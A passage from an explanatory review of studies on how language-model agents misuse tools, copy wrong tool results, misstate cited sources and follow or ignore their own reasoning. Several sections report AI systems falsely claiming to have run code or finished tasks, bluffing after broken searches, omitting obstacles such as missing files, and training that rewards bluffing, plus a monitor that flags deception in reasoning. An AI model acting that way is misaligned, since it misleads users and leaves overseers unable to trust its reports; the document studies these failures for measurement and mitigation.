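Distracting text lowered accuracy without tools by 4 to 10 points and had a smaller effect with them, so the gap narrowed for all three models. A further test also suggests that the distractors don't explain the gap. Giving Qwen3-4B clean evidence raised its GSM8K accuracy with tools by only 0.4 points, while a calculator that always returned the correct final answer raised it by 37 points.

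To recover some of the loss, the researchers added a gate, a small classifier that runs when the model tries to finish. If the gate predicts that the answer is wrong but fixable, the model has to take another step with the tool. On held-out GSM8K problems, the gate raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 50.6% to 69.1%, and adding a self-criticism step raised it to 74.9%, recovering about three quarters of the loss. The better of the two versions recovered 23% of the loss for Qwen3-32B and 5% for GPT-4.1-mini. On HotpotQA, no model gained more than 2 points. Even Qwen3-4B's best GSM8K result was about 8 points below its accuracy without the tool.

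The HotpotQA rows matter most for factual accuracy, and the total loss there was at most 2.5 points. All four stages also used the same supplied text, so the models without tools did not have to rely on memory, as they would in a closed-book test. The experiment shows that calling tools can lower scores, but it provides little evidence about whether web search is worth that loss when the model doesn't know a fact.

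### Calls to tools that don't exist or don't fit

*Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection* (Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes five kinds of tool-use error. A model can request a tool that doesn't exist, choose a real one that doesn't suit the task, give it invalid inputs, leave out required inputs, or write an output itself without calling the tool. The model makes no false statement to the user by requesting a nonexistent tool, but it does if it then invents a result.

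In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) tested whether training a model to reason better makes it invent more tools. They wrote requests for 296 tools that the model did not have. In one test, the model had no tools, and the request named the one to use, such as "get_restaurant_address". In the other, it had only an irrelevant tool, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. The right response in both was to say that the necessary tool was missing. A grading model counted a response as a hallucination if it used an invented or irrelevant tool.

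In their main experiment, Yin and colleagues trained two versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on tasks that require tools, using reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. One version had to write out its reasoning before acting and the other called tools directly, but their training was otherwise the same. The researchers then tried two remedies on the reasoning version. A higher reward means more success on ordinary tool tasks.

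| Model | Hallucinated, no tool | Hallucinated, irrelevant tool | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Trained to call tools directly | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| Trained to reason, then call | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |
| Reasoning version, told not to use missing tools | 87.5% | 98.9% | 0.44 |
| Reasoning version, trained to prefer honest responses | 55.8% | 71.4% | 0.34 |

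The reasoning step made a large difference, but it also made the training more effective, as measured by the reward. The extra hallucinations could come from reasoning itself or from the model learning more strongly that calling tools earns reward. General damage to the model is a less likely cause, because its scores on two instruction-following tests fell by only 1.4 and 2.6 points, and its score on a separate tool-use test rose from 13.6 to 23.5.

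Training on GSM8K, which involves no tools, also raised both hallucination rates. This suggests the effect isn't only a habit learned from tool tasks.

The evidence from other models is weaker. Models trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 had higher rates than ordinary versions of similar models, but the pairs also differed in other training. Switching on Qwen3-8B's built-in reasoning mode raised its rate from 36.2% to 56.8% with an irrelevant tool, but only from 4.1% to 5.4% with no tool, a difference of about four responses out of 296. For Qwen3-32B, the rate rose by about four percentage points in both conditions.

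The test setup may have raised the rates. Requests that name a missing tool encourage the model to respond as if the tool exists. In the irrelevant-tool test, the prompt told reasoning models to think first and then make function calls, which could have encouraged a call even when none was appropriate. The no-tool test had no such instruction, so its rise to 90.2% is the stronger result.

Telling the model not to use missing tools barely helped. Yin and colleagues also trained it on pairs of responses, where the preferred response said so if the tool was missing and used the tool if it was available. Hallucinations fell substantially but stayed above their level before any training. The reward also fell, from 0.45 to 0.34, losing about half of the gain from the reasoning training. The researchers describe the trade-off between reliability and usefulness as unavoidable, but they tested only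 these two remedies on one small model.

*ToolRLA* (2026) reports a better result for a more ordinary problem, in which models invent tool names even though real tools exist for the task. Its system lists the valid tools at every step and checks each name before running a call. If a name is unknown, the model receives an error with the valid names and can try again. About 5% of the training examples show this kind of recovery. Together with reinforcement learning, these measures cut invented calls from about 8% to under 1%. So reinforcement learning doesn't always increase invented calls, although this test did not include requests that needed a missing tool.

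### Whether newer models do the same

Yin and colleagues' main results come from open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Newer and larger models still make bad tool calls, but in some settings they now rarely invent tools. When none of the available tools was relevant, the leading models that Zeng and colleagues tested correctly made no call 80.2% of the time on average, compared with 62.5% for open models.

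In *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents*, Iyer (2026) tested ten models, including Claude Opus 4.8, on prompts designed to provoke bad tool calls. Each model used two kinds of interface, one that restricts its output to the listed tools and input types, and one that lets it write requests as free text, which software then interprets. The models invented 34 tools with free text and 3 with the restricted interface, all 3 from the two weakest open models.

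With free text, every model made bad calls, at rates from 13% to 57%. Claude Opus 4.8's rate was 13%, but all eight of its errors were inputs of the wrong type, not invented tools. Size alone did not help, since a model with 675 billion parameters did about as badly as ones with 7 or 8 billion. When Iyer merged tools from several servers into one list, the ten models made 154 bad calls, some of them by leading models. One cause was clashing names among tools on different servers.

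Bad calls are also common in long tasks. *StateMirror* (2026) found at least one hallucinated call in 43.9% of 4,398 coding-agent trajectories. These include calls based on false assumptions about the agent's surroundings, as well as calls to invented tools. The share was 46.6% in failed attempts and 32.3% in successful ones. The calls may have caused some of the failures, but failed attempts may also run longer and so have more chances for a bad call.

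None of these newer studies compares the same model before and after reasoning training, so they neither confirm nor refute the main finding of *The Reasoning Trap* for current models. They do suggest that the interface matters a great deal. Software can reject any request for a tool that isn't on its list, no matter how the developer trained the model.

Such a check can't catch a valid call to the wrong tool. Healy and colleagues tried to detect these and other bad calls from the hidden states of three small open models, and their method was 73% to 86% accurate. Comparing the model's calls across several runs of the same request was about 94% accurate, but it takes more computation and can miss mistakes the model repeats. For Qwen-7B, it caught only 45% of the bad calls, compared with 74% for the hidden-state method.

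## From a tool's result to the answer

A model can still introduce errors when it turns a tool's result into an answer. Small open models usually copy the result, even when it is wrong and they had the right answer in memory. Some models have hidden a tool's failure from the user. Public search products often make statements that the pages they cite don't support.

### When the result contradicts the model's memory

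In *MemToC*, Varlamov, Zinnatullin and colleagues (2026) tested what models do when a tool disagrees with their memory. Each model first gave its best guess on 542 short factual questions without a tool. It then received each question again with a tool result that the researchers had made right or wrong. The wrong results were plausible and of the same type as the right answer, such as a different person or year. The researchers knew the correct answers, so they could tell which source was right.

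The table gives the range across four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families.

| Memory | Tool result | Best response | What the models did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Keep the answer from memory | Kept it in 6.5% to 17.1% of cases |
| Wrong | Right | Use the tool's answer | Used it in 86.0% to 93.1% of cases |
| Wrong | Wrong | Reject both and point out the conflict | Repeated the tool's answer in 78.4% to 86.0% of cases |

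When their memory was wrong, the models followed a wrong tool result only about 6 to 15 percentage points less often than a correct one. Measuring only how often models follow their tools would not show this, because it counts correct and wrong results together.

The models had to guess even when unsure, so some of their right answers may have been lucky, and it is reasonable for a model to give up a lucky guess. Varlamov and colleagues still regard the shares of right answers that models kept as upper bounds for ordinary use. In two of the four families, a probe of the model's internal state ranked the correct answer near the top even while the model repeated the tool's wrong result, so those models had not lost the fact.

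How a result is presented also affects whether a model uses it. Qwen repeated wrong values 35 points less often, and Llama 11 points less often, when the same values were presented as a retrieved passage instead of a tool's output. But Llama also used correct values 12 points less often, so it seems to have relied less on passages in general. Tests that use only retrieved text may therefore underestimate how readily models rely on a tool's output.

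Users get no warning of these conflicts. Two annotators read 120 responses to wrong tool results and found none that mentioned a disagreement. The researchers had asked for a final answer in a fixed format, which may have discouraged comments.

### When following the tool still pays

Copying the tool's result can be a good policy for a model that knows little. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had the right answer in memory for about 30% of the questions. Suppose it is always right when its memory and the tool are both right, and otherwise behaves as it did in the test. If *k* is the share of answers it knows and *r* is the share of tool results that are right, its accuracy with the tool is

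*r* × [*k* + 0.931 × (1 − *k*)] + (1 − *r*) × 0.171 × *k*.

With *k* at 0.30, this exceeds the model's accuracy from memory as long as the tool is right more than about 28% of the time. A model that behaved the same way but could answer 90% of the questions correctly from memory would need a tool that is right about 89% of the time. Copying a mediocre tool therefore reduces accuracy more as models get better at answering from memory.

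Good tool results can help a great deal. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes an experiment in which researchers gave models summaries of relevant articles from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. The best setup scored 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.27 without the summaries. The summaries probably contained PolitiFact's verdicts, so the models may only have had to copy them.

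Making models more skeptical of tools has side effects. When Varlamov and colleagues warned Llama that the tool might be unreliable, it kept its own right answers 13 percentage points more often but used correct tool results 7 points less often. It was also 61 points less likely to decline to answer when the tool returned an error. An instruction to withhold the answer and report any disagreement cut its use of correct results from 88% to 24%.

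Training worked better for some models. After training on examples of the right choice, Llama kept 14 percentage points more of its right answers and Gemma kept 17 points more, with no detectable drop in how often they used correct tool results. The same training did not help Qwen. Mistral kept 42 points more of its right answers but used correct tool results 28 points less often, so it had mostly learned to reject tool results.

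The one larger model in the study, a compressed 70-billion-parameter Llama, kept 21% of its right answers. The study included none of the leading commercial models, but a stronger model can also lose right answers after a search. In Wu and colleagues' test, described earlier, forcing GPT-5.5 to search changed 19 of every 100 answers from right to wrong, according to the stored answer key. That test did not control whether the search results were correct.

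### When the tool returns an error

An error message gives the model nothing to copy, so it has to answer from memory or decline. In MemToC, the four smaller models declined 74% to 99.5% of the time when the tool returned a service-unavailable error. The wording of the error made a large difference. Qwen declined 89% of the time after that error but only 43% after a timeout or a permission-denied error.

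Declining isn't always the best response, because the model may know the answer. When Llama was denied permission, it used a correct memory in 35% of the cases where it had one, compared with 9% when the service was unavailable. But it also declined less often when its memory was wrong, 54% of the time rather than 90%. Across the whole question set, that comes to about 41 more right answers and up to 136 more wrong ones.

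A model that answers from memory after a failed search should also disclose the failure. In OpenAI's test with broken browsing tools, described earlier, 61% of o3's responses and 11% of gpt-5-thinking's were deceptive. These are not rates of factual error, because a model can invent a search and still give the right answer.

OpenAI attributes some deception to reinforcement learning. If a grader can't tell a bluff from a real success, the training rewards bluffing. To counter this, OpenAI gave gpt-5-thinking tasks that were partly or entirely impossible and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't complete them. The tasks had three kinds of obstacle:

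- Coding tasks that were too large or required network access or hardware the model didn't have.
- Questions that required a tool, such as a web browser, that OpenAI had disabled or set to return error codes.
- Requests with an essential part missing, such as a question about an image that wasn't there.

Deceptive responses were also less common from gpt-5-thinking than from o3 on impossible coding tasks (17% against 47%) and on questions with missing images (9% against 87%). These tests closely resemble the training tasks. On AbstentionBench, a set of questions that a model should decline because they are unanswerable or lack information, gpt-5-thinking correctly declined 53% of the time and o3 44%. The smaller gain suggests that the training carried over only partly to other kinds of obstacles. The two models also differ in other ways, so the training may not explain the whole improvement.

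### False and incomplete reports of actions

In April 2025, the research lab Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 often wrote that it had run Python code, though it had no tool for running code. OpenAI has acknowledged that o3 sometimes made false statements about its actions, such as that it had finished tasks it hadn't.

To see how often this happens in ordinary use, OpenAI ran a monitor over the written reasoning from a large, representative set of conversations. The monitor flagged deception in about 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of those from a near-final gpt-5-thinking. In a separate check on labeled conversations, 81% of the monitor's flags were correct, and it caught 84% of the deceptive cases. If deception was more common in the labeled set than in ordinary use, a larger share of the flags in ordinary use would be false alarms.

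The deception rate fell in all but one of the categories OpenAI measured. The exception was responses that omitted citations despite an instruction to include them, though in many of these the model had no relevant source to cite. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a different, early method that trains models to report when they have broken instructions or taken unintended shortcuts.

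The problem persists in newer models. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, reports that these models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Added instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions. An omission can mislead a user even if every statement is true. For example, if a model can't open a file of sales figures and reports an estimated total without mentioning the problem, the user will assume the total came from the file.

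### How an early error reaches the answer

Each tool result stays in the context for later steps, so an early error can affect what the model looks up next. Suppose a model has to find the birth year of the director of *The Great Silence*, and its first search wrongly names Sergio Leone. The model then looks up Leone, finds the year 1929 on a reliable page and answers "1929". The actual director, Sergio Corbucci, was born in 1926. A grader that checks only whether the last page gives Leone's birth year will miss the error.

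Small errors add up in longer chains. If an answer depends on four lookups, each right 95% of the time, and the model never corrects a mistake, the answer will be right only about 81% of the time. MemToC suggests that small models would correct few such mistakes, though it tested single steps, not whole chains. Errors also carry over between answers in a conversation. In HalluHard, false references from the first turn reappeared in later turns.

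### Fixes that fail when the tools change

Preventing bad tool calls is one way to keep errors out of a trajectory. In *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Qi, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested five methods for doing this. Three retrain the model, and two adjust its internal state as it runs. The researchers tuned each method on a standard set of tools, then changed the tools' names, descriptions or inputs. A correct tool was always available.

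The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct chose a wrong or nonexistent tool. The two rows with renamed inputs also include calls to the right tool with wrong inputs.

| Change to the tools | No method | Average of the five methods |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.7% | 14.8% |
| Equivalent tool with a new name | 50.4% | 55.2% |
| New description | 31.5% | 33.8% |
| Renamed inputs | 46.1% | 45.1% |
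| New name, description and inputs | 59.6% | 63.9% |
| Similar but unsuitable tools added | 38.0% | 41.0% |
| Average | 41.4% | 42.3% |

Qi and colleagues call this pattern hallucination escape. A method reduces errors in some setups and increases them in others, so the average doesn't fall. All five methods showed this pattern on both Llama and a Qwen model. The average increase in errors was small, and a developer whose tools never change would still benefit from the methods. But they also did poorly when the tools stayed the same and the question changed. When a method corrected the call for one question, 37% to 50% of the time it introduced a new error on a related question that required a different tool.

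The likely cause is that models habitually choose certain tools for certain requests. Qi and colleagues removed the list of tools and asked six models to write a call for each request ten times. On average, a model's most common choice of tool for a request made up 61% to 78% of its attempts. Errors were rare when the tools on the list matched these habits. When they didn't match, errors were more common on requests for which a model's habit was stronger. The five methods strengthened the habits. These results suggest that models don't always favor the text in their context over their memory. In MemToC, they used a tool's output over what they remembered, but here they used remembered tool names even when the correct ones were listed.

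The researchers' remedy, EscapeGuard, needs no retraining. It works in three steps:

1. A probe reads the model's hidden states to detect a conflict between its habits and the listed tools.
2. If the probe finds a conflict, the software increases the model's attention to the tools' names and descriptions while it chooses.
3. It then increases attention to the chosen tool's required inputs while the model writes the call.

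EscapeGuard reduced wrong choices of tool by 9.0 points and lowered the average error rate across all six setups, including the standard one, by 23.6 points. It requires access to the model's internals, so users of a commercial model can't add it themselves. Qi and colleagues measured bad calls, not false answers, and some bad calls never affect the answer because software can reject a tool name that isn't on the list. Four recent, stronger models made fewer errors, but without any mitigation, renaming the tools still raised their rate of wrong choices from between 3.9% and 8.6% to between 19.6% and 31.4%.

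### Whether Google's AI Overviews match their sources

Even when a search returns sound pages, the answer may misstate them or add claims they don't contain. The largest public test of this covers AI Overviews, the summaries that Google's Gemini model writes above the search results. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, entered 55,393 trending queries in March and April 2026 and received 7,583 overviews. They used a language model to split the overviews into claims and compare 98,020 of them with the text of the cited pages.

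| Verdict | Example | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly supported | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for *Sinners*. | 84.6% |
| Supported in broader terms | The 2026 Oscars should end around 10:30 p.m. | 4.4% |
| Not in any cited page | Tickets for the Coachella festival are available on AXS. | 7.0% |
| Contradicted by a cited page | Artemis II orbits the Moon. The page describes a flyby. | 2.7% |
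| Cited pages disagree | *Good Grief* came out in 2024. One page gives 2023. | 1.4% |

The last three groups, which make up 11.0% of the claims, are unsupported but not necessarily false. The claim about Coachella tickets may be true even though no cited page mentions AXS. The 2.7% that contradict a cited page are more likely to be false, but sometimes the page may be wrong. Xu and colleagues didn't check whether the claims were true, so their audit doesn't measure the rate of factual error.

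The 11.0% may also be too high. The researchers didn't read cited posts and videos on social media, and more than half of the unsupported claims came from overviews that cited at least one. If the unread posts and videos supported all of those claims, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Weather forecasts also changed between the time Google wrote an overview and the time the researchers saved the page, so some accurate claims counted as unsupported.

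The test was also lenient because it accepted support from any page cited in the overview, so a claim could pass even if the link beside it led to the wrong page. Unsupported claims were unevenly spread. About 42% of the overviews had none, while in 2.7% of overviews more than half of the claims were unsupported.

### Unsupported statements and inaccurate answers

In a later audit, *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) measured support and accuracy separately. In September 2026, they sent Google 3,611 health questions from HealthBench, an OpenAI test in which physicians listed what a good answer to each question should include and avoid. Google returned an overview for 96.4% of the questions.

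According to a classifier, the cited pages supported 47.1% of the cited statements it could check. The classifier was stricter than human readers, and correcting for this raised the estimate to 56.7%, plus or minus about 12 points. Of all statements, 20.8% made factual claims without a citation. In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child had bumped their head. The overview's advice to keep the child awake did not appear on any of the cited pages.

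Xu and colleagues found support for 94.8% of claims in a sample of only 74 health overviews. The questions probably explain part of the gap, since HealthBench questions average 44 words and often describe a complicated situation. The methods also differ. Agnoli and colleagues checked statements against the pages cited for them, while Xu and colleagues accepted support from any page the overview cited.

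A language model graded the overviews' accuracy against the physicians' lists. The overviews earned 54.2% of the available points, with 89% of the lost points due to missing content and 11% due to errors. On a general check for incorrect information, 93.4% of the overviews passed. But for 2,065 overviews, the physicians had named specific inaccurate or harmful claims to avoid, and 22.2% of these overviews made at least one such claim.

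Agnoli and colleagues found no relationship between how well the cited pages supported an overview and how well it scored on accuracy and completeness. Overviews without citations scored 40.4%, about the same as the 39.2% for those with citations. Gemini may have written the answers mostly from memory, or written them first and then looked for pages to cite. The pages may also have been outdated. To find out, the researchers would have to compare Gemini's answers to the same questions with and without search.

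The result doesn't show that support is irrelevant to truth. Most of the lost points were for omissions, and a page can support every statement in an answer that leaves out something important. Errors by the classifier and the grader would also hide a weak relationship. The researchers did find a slight positive relationship among shorter questions. A stronger test would check each statement for both support and truth.

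### News and civic questions

Audits of news answers often combine false statements and sourcing problems in one figure. Tech Brew's *News summaries from AI chatbots have major accuracy problems* (2025) covers a follow-up to a BBC test of four assistants. The follow-up found significant problems in 76% of Gemini's responses, 37% of Copilot's, 36% of ChatGPT's and 30% of Perplexity's. But 72% of Gemini's responses had a sourcing problem, such as a wrong attribution or no source, so the 76% is a poor measure of how often Gemini made false statements. The false statements included Perplexity's claim that surrogacy is illegal in the Czech Republic, where the law doesn't regulate it.

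*Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, checks chatbots' answers against the facts. The charity put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Its staff compared the responses to 22 of the questions with answers they had prepared and scored them on five criteria, including accuracy, use of sources, timeliness and consistency. Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the main false claims about the sensitive civic topics in the test, such as voter ID and asylum support.

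The chatbots sometimes presented old information as current or missed a change in policy. Several also described rules that apply in one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere in the country. A citation check could miss both kinds of error, because an old page or a page about England may fully support the statement. Twenty-two questions are too few to estimate how often chatbots are wrong in general, but repeating them daily showed that a chatbot can answer the same question differently from one day to the next.

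## What happens when the reasoning is changed or removed

Researchers test whether a model's written reasoning is faithful by editing, replacing or deleting it and checking whether the answer changes. These experiments show that written reasoning can strongly influence what a model does. But models often give the same answer after an edit that should have changed it, especially when they can work out the answer some other way.

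### What an intervention test can prove

If the reasoning produced the answer, changing the reasoning should change the answer. *Project Ariadne* (2026) turns this idea into a formal test for agents. The answer *a* to a question *q* depends on the question and the reasoning steps:

*a* = *f*(*q*, *s*₁, …, *s*ₙ).

The tester replaces one step with a thought that contradicts it, and the agent generates the later steps again from there. In the earlier question about the birth year of the director of *The Great Silence*, the tester could change Sergio Corbucci to Sergio Leone in the trace. If the answer then changes from 1926 to 1929, the thought affected the answer.

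If editing the trace changes the answer, that suggests the text of the trace can affect the result. It doesn't show that the model followed the argument, because the model may have just copied a word from the edited text. Something missing from the trace may also have affected the answer. Models can also give different answers to the same prompt by chance, so the tester has to know how often the answer changes without an edit.

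An unchanged answer shows that the model did not need that step in that case. The model may have ignored its reasoning, but it may also have corrected the false step or known the answer from memory. Memory is a particular problem with HotpotQA, the question set used in the ReAct experiment. When Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet (2026), in *DeepStress*, replaced all of the agents' search results with factually wrong documents, the agents still answered many HotpotQA questions from memory. Editing a thought might make just as little difference on such questions.

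Rousseau and colleagues made a no-reasoning version of one agent with software that closes the reasoning block as soon as the model opens it. This removes the content of the reasoning, but it also puts the model in an unfamiliar format. *Why2Speak* (2026) separates the two effects in a model that decides whether to intervene or abstain. Cutting the reasoning short changed many decisions, but replacing the missing part with neutral filler of the same length changed even more. Keeping the first half of the original reasoning moved decisions back toward those the model made with all of it. The content therefore had some influence, but a simple deletion test would have overstated it.

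### Edits that redirect an agent

The ReAct paper includes an early demonstration that editing an agent's reasoning can change its actions. The agent was playing ALFWorld, a text game in which it does household tasks by writing commands such as "go to cabinet 1" and reading what happens. In one game, the agent failed after writing a false statement in a thought. When a person deleted the false sentence and added some hints to a later thought, the agent completed the task. Yao and colleagues note that the person had to edit only two thoughts instead of typing tens of actions.

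The demonstration shows that a person can steer an agent through its thoughts. But it covers only one game, and the hints may have given the agent information it lacked, so it is weak evidence of how much the agent's own thoughts usually guide it. Yao and colleagues left a systematic study to future work.

Another version of the prompt was used to test whether the kind of thought matters. The thoughts in its examples covered only the goal and the current subgoal, leaving out when a subgoal was complete, what to do next and where an object was likely to be. The average success rate over six prompts fell from 57% to 48%, and the best prompt's rate from 71% to 53%. The content of the example thoughts therefore seems to have helped PaLM, the model tested.

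In newer experiments, researchers edit the reasoning systematically. *Agentic Critical Training* (2026), which describes a training method for agents, reports a test on 400 pairs of ALFWorld actions. The researchers gave the model a plausible but incorrect argument for the worse action. The original model followed the argument 81.75% of the time and chose the right action only 2.25% of the time. After training, the model followed the argument 28.25% of the time and chose correctly 50.75% of the time.

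The original model's choices depended heavily on the written reasoning, which made it easy to mislead. The trained model was more accurate because it followed false reasoning less often. A test that edits the reasoning and treats every unchanged answer as a failure would therefore penalize the more accurate model. When the trained model had to choose without writing any reasoning, its accuracy fell from 86.5% to 80.75%, so the reasoning helped, but the model still chose correctly most of the time without it.

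Reasoning can also affect a model's choice of action early on but stop affecting it later. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, in a small maze where it had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. They interrupted its reasoning at many points and forced it to choose a move. The average probability of the move it eventually made rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.92 in the last quarter.

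In half of the decisions, the preferred move stopped changing before the model was 49% of the way through its reasoning. For 753 decisions, the researchers could identify where the trace explicitly states the final choice of move. The preference had almost always settled earlier, by a median of 523 tokens (pieces of words). The trace could therefore appear to still be comparing moves when further reasoning would no longer change the choice. Editing only the last few thoughts could also show no effect on the move, even if the early thoughts had decided it.

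When Okcu and colleagues replaced the start of the reasoning with reasoning from a different decision, the forced move tended to follow the substituted text. Editing the model's hidden states gave much less control, although probes could read information about the maze from them. As with the probe for tool necessity, the model might not have used the information that a classifier could extract. In three cases, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its chosen direction but still tried to move that way.

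When a model's action changes to match edited reasoning, the model may only be copying words from the text. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) raises this problem for models that navigate from images, since a model might copy "turn right" from a trace without following the reasoning. The researchers therefore changed only the direction words and left the scene description intact. The model's planned paths got worse, which confirms that those words mattered. But a model that was only copying would also depend on those words, so the result doesn't show that the model used the rest of the reasoning.

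### Placebo thoughts in ReAct prompts

The best-known challenge to ReAct came from Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*. They tested whether ReAct's success on ALFWorld came from its thoughts. A ReAct prompt for this game contains two worked examples, and they changed those examples in six ways:

- **Guidance first:** All the thoughts come at the start of the example instead of between actions.
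- **General guidance first:** The thoughts also come first, but they refer to "the object" or "the desired location" instead of naming them.
- **Placebo:** The thoughts contain nothing about the task, only phrases such as advice to take a deep breath and work step by step.
- **Reordered:** The steps within each thought appear in reverse order.
- **Failures:** The example includes two invalid actions, each followed by the game's response that nothing happens.
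- **Explained failures:** The example also includes thoughts that explain why those actions failed.

The table shows the percentage of games each model completed.

| Prompt | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-3.5-Instruct | GPT-4 | Claude Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 27.6 | 44.7 | 23.3 | 56.6 |
| Guidance first | 46.6 | 61.9 | 43.3 | 50.0 |
| General guidance first | 41.0 | 50.7 | 33.3 | 46.6 |
| Placebo | 30.0 | 41.0 | 36.6 | 30.0 |
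| Reordered | 28.3 | 42.5 | 30.0 | 50.0 |
| Failures | 43.3 | 47.0 | 50.0 | 53.3 |
| Explained failures | 41.6 | 44.7 | 36.6 | 30.0 |

Verma and colleagues attribute ReAct's performance to the similarity between the examples and the task, not to the content of the thoughts or their position between actions. When both examples came from a different type of household task, the success rate fell to between 0% and 6.6% for all four models. Replacing object names in the examples with synonyms, such as "cupboard" for "cabinet", cut GPT-3.5-Turbo's success rate from 27.6% to 1.6% but slightly raised GPT-3.5-Instruct's.

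The evidence against placing thoughts between actions is fairly strong. Moving the guidance to the start raised success by 17 to 20 points for the three GPT models. Claude Opus did worse, but only by about four games out of 60. However, this result is about where the thoughts were placed, and the models still had useful guidance to follow.

The placebo results support the broader conclusion less well. With placebo thoughts, GPT-4 completed 22 of 60 games instead of 14, which could be due to chance. Claude Opus completed 18 instead of 34, which is much harder to explain by chance. The two GPT-3.5 models played 134 games each, and their scores changed by less than 4 points. Claude's drop is the clearest placebo effect, and it suggests that the content of the thoughts mattered for that model.

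Useful guidance at the start also beat the placebo for all four models, by 7 to 21 points. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the thoughts' content, because their position also differs between the two prompts. But specific guidance beat general guidance for every model, and those two prompts put the thoughts in the same place. The finding about similar examples doesn't rule out a role for thoughts either, because an example from a different task contains the wrong thoughts as well as the wrong actions.

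*Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?* (Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati, 2025), a revised version of the paper, adds prompts with no thoughts. A later version of GPT-4 completed 70% of the games without thoughts but only 26.7% with ReAct, while Claude Opus completed 43.3% without thoughts and 56.6% with them. ReAct's thoughts didn't help GPT-4, but the 43-point drop means that they had a large effect, so evidence that thoughts are unhelpful doesn't show that they have no effect on what the model does.

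The revision also changes GPT-3.5-Instruct's ReAct score from 44.7% to 50.7%, so the model's gain from putting the guidance first drops to 11 points. It adds tests on WebShop, a simulated online store, but every model succeeded less than 10% of the time, which leaves little room for differences between prompts.

Another limit is that the researchers changed the examples in the prompt, not the thoughts the models wrote while playing. Bhambri and colleagues report that the models closely copied the format of the examples, so placebo examples probably led them to write placebo thoughts. But the examples still contained a full sequence of useful actions to imitate. The experiment shows how well a model plays after seeing different examples, but not whether a particular thought caused the next action. To test that, the researchers would have had to stop a game, edit the latest thought and let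 the model continue, as Yao and colleagues did once.

Verma and colleagues also found that 40% of GPT-3.5-Instruct's thoughts came just before an invalid action. This suggests that the model often failed to turn a thought into a legal move, but an invalid action can still follow from the thought before it. If a model writes that it will take a bottle and then tries to take one from a closed cabinet, the thought explains the action even though the action fails.

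ALFWorld tests planning, not factual accuracy. A thought in the game mostly sets out where to look or what to do next, while one in a factual search may also choose the query, interpret a page and combine facts from several pages. *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* (2026) reports that longer explicit reasoning correlated with lower accuracy in agents that answer questions by searching, but harder questions may lead to both longer reasoning and more errors.

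### Editing a checklist

Free-form reasoning is hard to test because it's often unclear what answer an edited thought should lead to. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem with tasks in which the model first writes a structure and a fixed rule then determines the answer from it. In one task, the model grades a chemistry answer by marking each item on a checklist true or false, and the grade is the number of true items.

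In one case, Qwen-3 8B marked seven checklist items true and gave a grade of 7. The researchers changed one item to false, left the student's answer as it was and asked for the grade again. The model answered 6, as the edited checklist required. If it had repeated 7, the grade would not have depended on the checklist, even though it matched the original one.

The researchers used two kinds of edit. If the model's structure was correct, they introduced a change that implied a different answer. If it was wrong, they replaced it with the correct one. They define the unfaithfulness gap as

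gap = (share of answers that match the structure before the edit) − (share that match it both before and after).

The gap is therefore the share of cases in which the answer matched the structure before the edit but not after it. Somov and colleagues tested 12 open models with 1.7 to 235 billion parameters on four datasets. The percentages below are averages over all 12 models, rounded to whole numbers.

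| Dataset and task | Structure | Edit | Match before | Match before and after | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem: grade a chemistry answer | True/false checklist | Flip items | 63 | 46 | 18 |
| AVeriTeC: check a claim | Answers to yes/no questions | Flip answers | 70 | 46 | 24 |
| TabFact: check a statement against a table | Database-style query | Change a column or operator | 29 | 22 | 7 |
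| CRUXEval: predict a program's output | Variable values at each line | Change a value | 46 | 23 | 24 |

TabFact's small gap is misleading because few answers matched the structure before the edit. Of those that did, about 25% no longer matched after the edit, compared with 28% on RiceChem, 35% on AVeriTeC and 51% on CRUXEval. So models often wrote a structure that agreed with their answer but did not update the answer when the structure changed.

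Models were also generally more likely to follow an edit to their reasoning that introduced an error than one that corrected an error. Correcting a model's reasoning may therefore leave the original mistake in its answer.

Qwen3-235B, the largest model, had the largest gap. Its answers matched its own program traces 74% of the time before the edit but matched the edited traces only 17% of the time, probably because it could work out the result from the code. Suppose a program adds one to a number and doubles the result. For an input of 3, the trace should show 4 and the output should be 8. If the researchers change the 4 to a 7, the edited trace implies an output of 14. A model that still answers 8 fails the test, even though 8 is the program's correct output.

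The test measures whether the structure determines the answer, so a low score isn't a sign of poor factual accuracy. A model can ignore an edited structure and still give a true answer, or it can give a false answer because it followed the edit.

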